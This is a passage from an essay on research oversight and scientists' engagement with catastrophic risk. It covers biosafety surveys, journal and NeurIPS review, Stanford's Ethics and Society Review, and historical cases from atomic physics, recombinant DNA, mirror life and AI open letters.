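*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a March and April 2024 survey of people who work on biosecurity or biosafety (preventing accidents). Of 1,096 people contacted, 541 answered at least some questions, and the analysis covers the 520 in the United States. On a five-point scale of how well each policy reduced risk, respondents gave the 2014 dual-use policy an average of 2.80 and the pandemic policy 2.65, both slightly below "moderately effective".

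Those are the opinions of people who help run the reviews, and a policy could make scientists think without reducing risk much. Two other results are more useful for judging engagement. Among academic respondents, 93 of 180 said their institution reviewed experiments for dual-use concerns even when the policy didn't require it. These extra reviews were much more common where the biosafety team had at least five people (56%) than where it had one (20%), though institutions with large teams also tend to do more of the risky research.

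Fifty of the 407 respondents didn't know whether their own workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy. Some of them may have dealt only with accidents. But if a university's biosafety staff don't know, the policy probably hasn't led to much discussion in its laboratories.

Staff time may be part of the reason, because talking through risks with a scientist takes more paid hours than filing a form. About 70% of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, and about 7% spent that much on biosecurity. Academic respondents rated the financial support for dual-use oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the rules on select agents, which are required by law.

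### Six papers in 16,000

The American Society for Microbiology's journals screened more than 16,000 manuscripts. They withheld two, in addition to the four modified papers, so they acted on about one in 2,700.

One explanation is that there was little danger to find. Most microbiology is useless to terrorists, and some authors had probably removed worrying details before submitting. The other explanation is that the screening missed things. Reviewers know the biology, but few have training in how people might misuse it, and they read a paper mainly to judge whether it is correct.

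Rereading a sample of the papers would not easily show which of these explanations is right. If specialists reread 1,000 papers chosen at random and found nothing worrying, the true rate of worrying papers could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That is 48 papers in 16,000, eight times as many as the journals acted on. The specialists would learn more by rereading only papers about the most dangerous microbes, or by submitting invented manuscripts with known problems and counting how many the reviewers caught.

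Even perfect screening at this stage comes too late to affect the experiment. Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Use Quickscan*, note that authorities often consider dual-use concerns only during publication. They describe a web tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office with 15 questions that scientists can answer before, during and after a project. Besides "yes" and "no", scientists can choose "unknown", which should lead to a conversation with a safety adviser. That is a sensible way to treat people with no view, because they can admit it and then get help. But the tool doesn't send answers to the office, so the office can't use them to find out whether anyone's plans changed.

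### What do the rules cost?

Under the select agent rules, laboratories must register and staff must get security clearance before they can work with the listed microbes and toxins. By the end of 2007 the FBI had cleared about 15,000 people, according to the National Academies. In the survey of American life scientists that year, 28 respondents had dropped at least one project because of these rules. Only 458 of the nearly 2,000 respondents had ever worked with select agents. If all 28 came from that group, about 6% of it had dropped a project.

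A dropped project doesn't show whether a scientist engaged with the risks. She may have concluded that the work was too dangerous, or she may have switched to an unregulated microbe to avoid the paperwork. In the second case, the rules changed her behaviour without leading her to form a view about misuse. The 15% of respondents who had changed their work because they feared bioterrorism must at least have thought about the danger.

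The newer restrictions have drawbacks too. 虎嗅网 reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, even though the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Stopping harmless work could also reduce engagement, because scientists who have seen a review stop a colleague's project for no good reason may focus on getting past the next review.

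### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Machine learning's best-known experiment with review took place at publication. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. Researchers whose work was theoretical and had no foreseeable effect on society could say so.

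The requirement led researchers to write more about harm. Only two of the 100 highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned possible harms, whereas every author at NeurIPS in 2020 at least had to decide what to write. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements in 2021. Authors discussed topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed.

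Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the conference's 2020 papers. They concluded that a requirement like this needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of what authors write. The incentives in 2020 were weak. An author who spent a week thinking about misuse and found nothing to worry about could submit the same sentence as one who wrote it ten minutes before the deadline, and neither would hear back unless a reviewer raised a concern.

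The organisers reported that only 13 of about 9,500 submissions went to ethics reviewers, and said they rejected four because of ethical concerns. As with the microbiology journals, the low numbers could mean that the papers posed little danger or that reviewers noticed little of it. The second explanation is more plausible here than in microbiology, because most of the reviewers had never had to look for such problems.

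In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One item was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and answering "no" was not grounds for rejection. Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a paragraph, but a good checklist can name a danger that an author would not have thought of when given only a blank space for "broader impact".

### A condition of getting the grant

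Funders often ask about a project's effects on society, but usually only the good ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' forms use terms like "public benefit", so applicants have little reason to mention harm. It describes one exception in Britain, where nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of risks with their grant applications.

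Stanford University went further. Since 2020, a Stanford institute that funds AI research has withheld grants until applicants complete an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will change the design to reduce those risks. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, from a panel that includes philosophers, anthropologists and computer scientists. If the reviewers aren't satisfied, the applicants have to respond, sometimes more than once.

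The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for responses on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. One large project was to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. The applicants committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

In a survey of the small projects' lead researchers, 58% said the review had influenced their design. That is probably 15 of 26 people. CASBS, a Stanford research centre involved in the review, gives a margin of error from 37% to 77%. The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked for details. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and one of those teams was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape their work later,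 and five reported no change. The last person thought the panel's comments could have made a difference, but had already collected the data.

Some evidence also suggests that the review prompted new thinking. In 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised issues that the applicants hadn't mentioned, and eight interviewees said the process had made them consider something new. One engineer said the team feared embarrassment in front of the panel, so they spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". Nearly all the interviewees were new to structured ethics review, and only one named a conference requirement, which was that of NeurIPS.

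Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They didn't measure what researchers thought beforehand, so some of the 58% might have made the same changes anyway. The leaders of 12 projects didn't answer the survey. A few people had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review, and they were probably already more thoughtful about ethics.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of projects. In one, researchers wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the review's instructions made them realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help. Collaborations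 Pharmaceuticals had worked with similar technology for years before anyone outside the company raised the same danger.

The people who run the review wrote that account to persuade the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder, to adopt something similar, and they don't give a newer figure for how many projects changed. The Stanford Daily, a more independent source, reports that people have also asked the board to examine proposed projects outside the grant process, which suggests some interest in the review.

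### Timing, dialogue and consequences

There is stronger evidence that Stanford's review changes research than that the NeurIPS statements do. The review takes place before researchers commit to data and methods, gives them a reply from experts, and can delay their funding. Stanford introduced all three features together, so nobody knows how much each one contributes.

The evidence for early review is the most direct. The interviewee who had already collected data couldn't act on the panel's comments. Researchers who submit a finished paper to NeurIPS are in the same position, because they can still rewrite the paper but would have to repeat months of work to change the study.

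Dialogue with the panel seems to matter less than one might expect. Among people who had to respond to the panel, 67% said the review had influenced their design, compared with 58% of all respondents. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance. But everyone received written comments, so even those who didn't have to reply got more expert attention than most NeurIPS authors. All of the people who went through the longer exchange said they would submit another project voluntarily, compared with 63% of the rest.

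The threat to withhold money seems to work mainly by making people take part. The panel never blocked a grant in its first year, and the engineer's team worried about looking careless, not about losing funds. This matters for biology, where the new American policy has much harsher penalties. Fear of a five-year ban may make researchers think more carefully about risks, or just choose their words more carefully. Stanford's organisers saw some careful wording early on, when applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers then required every applicant to say what they would do about the risks they named.

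That was a good way to improve projects, but it may not help researchers judge how serious a risk is. A medical researcher complained that the review hadn't helped with "figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is", which is most of the question for catastrophic risk. The panel also raised catastrophic risk rarely, if at all. Bernstein and colleagues found 14 themes in the statements and comments, and loss of control was not among them, although "dual use" and "harms to society" could include some catastrophes. A researcher could pass the review with a thoughtful plan for reducing bias without ever considering whether people could lose control of AI.

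### Many harmless projects

Reviewing projects one at a time could miss a catastrophe that no single project would cause. Suppose 200 teams each find a way to cut the cost of training AI models by 2%. If the savings multiply, training becomes about 57 times cheaper, and far more people can afford to build a dangerous system. If a review panel asked each team whether its work made a catastrophe noticeably more likely, all 200 would truthfully answer no.

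A Stanford team made a similar argument when it proposed AI models for analysing satellite images. The team acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that the project added little risk because such governments could already collect the data they needed. The panel pointed out that this depended on an assumption about what those governments would prefer to use, but let the project go ahead without requiring a reply. The team's argument may well have been right, and the next team to propose a slightly better model could use it too.

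Funders can see the combined effect of many projects better than individual researchers can, because they see everything they fund. Stanford's staff already record the risks in every proposal, and could use those records to check whether many small projects were heading in the same worrying direction. It is less clear how they should respond if so, because rejecting the 200th team for what the other 199 have done seems unfair, and another funder might support the team anyway.

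The objection applies more strongly to using review to prevent catastrophe than to using it to get researchers to engage. A panel could ask applicants what AI could do if everyone in their area succeeded, and who could stop it if something went wrong. The answer needn't affect the grant. Applicants would have to think about the whole field to write it, and a panel that read 40 nearly identical answers could ask a few applicants to explain theirs in person.

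University funders can't ask that question of the companies that train the largest models. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make review a condition of something its research teams compete for, such as permission to hire staff or take on interns.

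## When have scientists taken up a catastrophic risk in their own field unprompted?

Scientists have occasionally raised a danger in their own field before any funder, conference or other institution asked them to. Physicists warned about the atomic bomb, geneticists about recombinant DNA and biologists about mirror life, with varying success. Some leading AI researchers have been warning about AI since 2023. In all four fields, most of the early concern came from a few people, who had to persuade colleagues who doubted the danger or had barely considered it.

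### Physicists who tried to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began worrying about an atomic bomb in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy was alien to science. Szilard had expected this, writing that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

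In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Their disagreement fits Bensinger's distinction between a cautious prediction and a cautious decision well.

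By March, experiments at Columbia had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted to. Szilard and his friends won over physicists in Britain, a group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and a doubtful Niels Bohr. Under their plan, journals would record the date they received a paper without printing it, so that each laboratory would still get credit for its work.

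They still needed the French group led by Frédéric Joliot, who refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team feared losing funding for nuclear power if others published first, and a mistaken news report suggested that Americans had already announced the key result. The Columbia group gave up. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

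A second attempt to restrict publication succeeded in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit, who had just joined a division of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on uranium. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about it. Ernest Lawrence, a prominent physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. Physicists had already withheld a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this wrong and chose a much scarcer material.

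These physicists restricted what they published, but they continued the research, and several helped to build the bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, concludes that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939 but that analysis of its implications was "neither wide-spread nor profound". *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the project, credits the early efforts at secrecy largely to foreign-born physicists. Their American-born colleagues were not used to thinking of their science as military. Both groups knew the physics, so the difference probably came from what the refugees knew about Hitler's government.

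In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They advocated international control of atomic power, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as their only way to stop an arms race. They did this even though they said in the preamble that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They also had time to think, because the Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by then and the pace of work was less intense, according to CERN Courier.

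The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, is usually named as the only scientist to quit on moral grounds. Those who stayed could still have a view about the bomb. Some believed it would shorten the war, and Szilard and Franck could argue against its use more effectively from inside the project.

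### Geneticists who paused

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing the technique worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues questioned its safety. In April 1974, he and a small group of scientists drafted a public letter asking other researchers to postpone such experiments too.

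According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked only for a temporary ban on two types of experiment, those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed the pause. That is hard to verify because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but publishing a banned experiment would have revealed the violation.

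In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued rules that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of self-government, but the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human". Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports Campos's view that the participants started writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. They may therefore have acted partly from fear of lawsuits, rather than from conscience alone.

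The geneticists gave up fairly little. Only seven months passed between the letter and the meeting, and researchers could do plenty of other experiments in the meantime. There was also hardly any industry to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an experiment that heightened safety fears also encouraged entrepreneurs, but Genentech, the company that made the technique famous, wasn't founded until 1976.

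The Asilomar organisers also set aside misuse. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare, but ruled it out as a topic because they feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to the meeting, had signed the convention but was planning secret weapons work with the new technique. Perhaps the organisers could not have reached agreement on accidents if they had also tried to settle weapons policy. But their choice let geneticists take part in the best-known discussion of danger in their field's history without considering what a hostile government might do. Dando and Rappert found much the same gap thirty years later.

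The feared accidents did not happen, and the American government relaxed its rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The geneticists couldn't have known this in 1974, so the outcome doesn't make their pause a mistake. But it does show that scientists can examine a risk seriously, act on it and still overestimate it.

### Biologists who gave up an ambition

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life made from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Nobody had created it as of November 2026, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026). In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create it. They warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural predators.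 Some of them had hoped to make such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

Five years earlier, in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation, and they settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who attended, told Ornes. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Chemists had published a brief warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but synthetic biologists hadn't examined it seriously because making one seemed far off.

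The prompt came from outside the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also helped recruit participants for the adversarial collaboration on AI, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and a staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study this and other dangers. In February 2022 Esvelt told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then consulted leading ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but said that "something about it was new to every person."

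A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror life would threaten humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, had assumed people would make antibodies against molecules of any shape. When he looked more closely, he found earlier steps in the immune response might fail, and became worried. Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to work towards mirror cells, said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. These scientists ended up with firm views because they had a specific objection to check and colleagues who knew the parts of the subject they didn't.

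Others remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror-image organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, puts mirror life at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Some critics also point out that certain sugars already exist in nature in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who wants experiments to test this and says they needn't bring mirror life any closer.

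The warning has had some effect. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at another Asilomar meeting signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for such work. Britain's public research funder only added the topic to its guidance on misuse, and as of February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in March the United Nations' scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

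It is less clear whether everyone has stopped. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, two of the 38 scientists wrote that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had halted. But in July, in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) noted that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell, though those laboratories may have since dropped it. Kalra and colleagues also expect that some scientists could go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk.

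Scientists have so far given up little by renouncing mirror life. Biologists once thought mirror cells might be useful for manufacturing mirror molecules, but Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that better chemistry has made that unnecessary. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak said the other motivation "is just that it's a challenge". Mirror life was also at least ten years away. The agreement would be harder to sustain if a drug company promised to make mirror life safely, as Glass imagines in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

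### What have AI researchers asked for?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Russell, but no leading company paused.

Two months later, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He gave two main reasons for changing his mind. He had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, and now thought it would happen sooner. He had also come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies can each study different material and immediately share what they learn, while people share knowledge slowly by explaining it to each other. Bengio had also shortened his estimate of when AI would surpass people after ChatGPT appeared.

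Hinton's reasons are specific enough to dispute. A critic could accept both and reply that fast learning doesn't give a system any tendency to seize control. Hinton also told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. The British biologists in Dando and Rappert's seminars said the same of their own work more often than anything else.

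At the end of May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss and to show how many experts took it seriously. They didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, which may be why company leaders could sign. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

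The signatories were a tiny part of the field. Tech Newsday's *AI experts advocate mitigating extinction risk* (2023) put their number at over 350 on release. Even if all 350 had been AI researchers, they would have been about 0.2% of the 165,226 authors on O'Donovan and colleagues' list. Many weren't, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, economists and pandemic scientists. But most researchers probably had no chance to sign before the release, so the figure is almost no guide to how many agreed. In AI Impacts' survey that year, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

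Later appeals were more demanding. In September 2025, over 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. The next month, Hinton and Bengio supported a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but anyone could, so the total measures public concern better than researchers' opinions. Even if 1,000 of them were AI authors, that would be only 0.6% of O'Donovan and colleagues' list.

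### What did the successful appeals have in common?

| | Atomic physics | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Refugee physicists | Scientists developing the technique | A funder and one biologist, then people in the field | Safety researchers, later joined by Hinton and Bengio |
| How concrete the danger was | A bomb, with war approaching | Escaped microbes that nobody had yet seen do harm | An organism nobody can make | Several dangers, from misuse to loss of control |
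| Who had to agree | A handful of laboratories | Laboratories using one new technique | The few groups interested in making it | Competing companies and their governments |
| What they had to give up | Publishing certain results | Two types of experiment, for months | One distant goal | More capable systems, for months or indefinitely |
| What followed | Failure in 1939, censorship in 1940 | A pause and then official rules | Work apparently stopped, with no binding ban | Much more discussion, but no collective pause |

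Agreement is easier in a small community because a single refusal can wreck it. If each laboratory independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, ten laboratories would all agree about 60% of the time, but a hundred would do so only about 0.6% of the time. AI has far more researchers than any of the other fields had, but only a few companies can train the largest models, so a pause in that work would need only their agreement. The bigger obstacle is that these companies have the most to lose from a pause.

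The prospect of commercial loss fits the pattern better than size does. The geneticists had almost no industry to protect, and mirror cells had lost their main practical use. The French physicists refused partly because they hoped to develop nuclear power. AI researchers would have to give up something they value much more. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

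Identifying specific experiments to forgo seems useful but not sufficient. A geneticist in 1974 could quickly check whether her work was on the list of such experiments, whereas someone improving a training method can't easily tell whether it contributes to a catastrophe. But the March 2023 letter named something specific, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the companies carried on anyway.

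The appeals that worked didn't require everyone to form a firm view. Geneticists who thought the danger was exaggerated still observed the pause, and physicists could follow Breit's rules because the journals did. Researchers can therefore change what they do even if most of them have thought little about the risk, as long as people in a few key positions have thought it through.

### What four cases can't show

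These cases are famous because scientists spoke up. They leave out the fields where scientists stayed silent, so they are a poor guide to why scientists speak up. Suppose 39 small fields and four large ones each faced a grave danger, and scientists acted in only three of the small ones. All three successes would come from small fields, yet scientists would have acted in only 8% of small fields, and four large fields would be too few to tell whether size mattered. Nobody has compiled a full list of fields that faced such dangers, and compiling one would be hard because a danger that no one raised and that never caused harm leaves no record.

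The cases also differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The mirror life research community is small and has little to give up, the concern is a single organism, and a well-funded group is organising meetings. Any of these might explain the response. It may also be too early to call the response a success.

The physicists' two attempts make a better comparison, because the subject and many of the people were the same. Between April 1939 and June 1940, war broke out and France came close to defeat, so the danger felt real to people like Lawrence. Breit also needed the agreement of journals and laboratories in only one country. He wrote as a member of a respected national body, whereas the French had heard from two refugees they didn't think spoke for anyone. These changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. But Fermi, who had called secrecy "Nuts!", didn't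 need to change his mind to keep his carbon measurement secret. He did so because George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.
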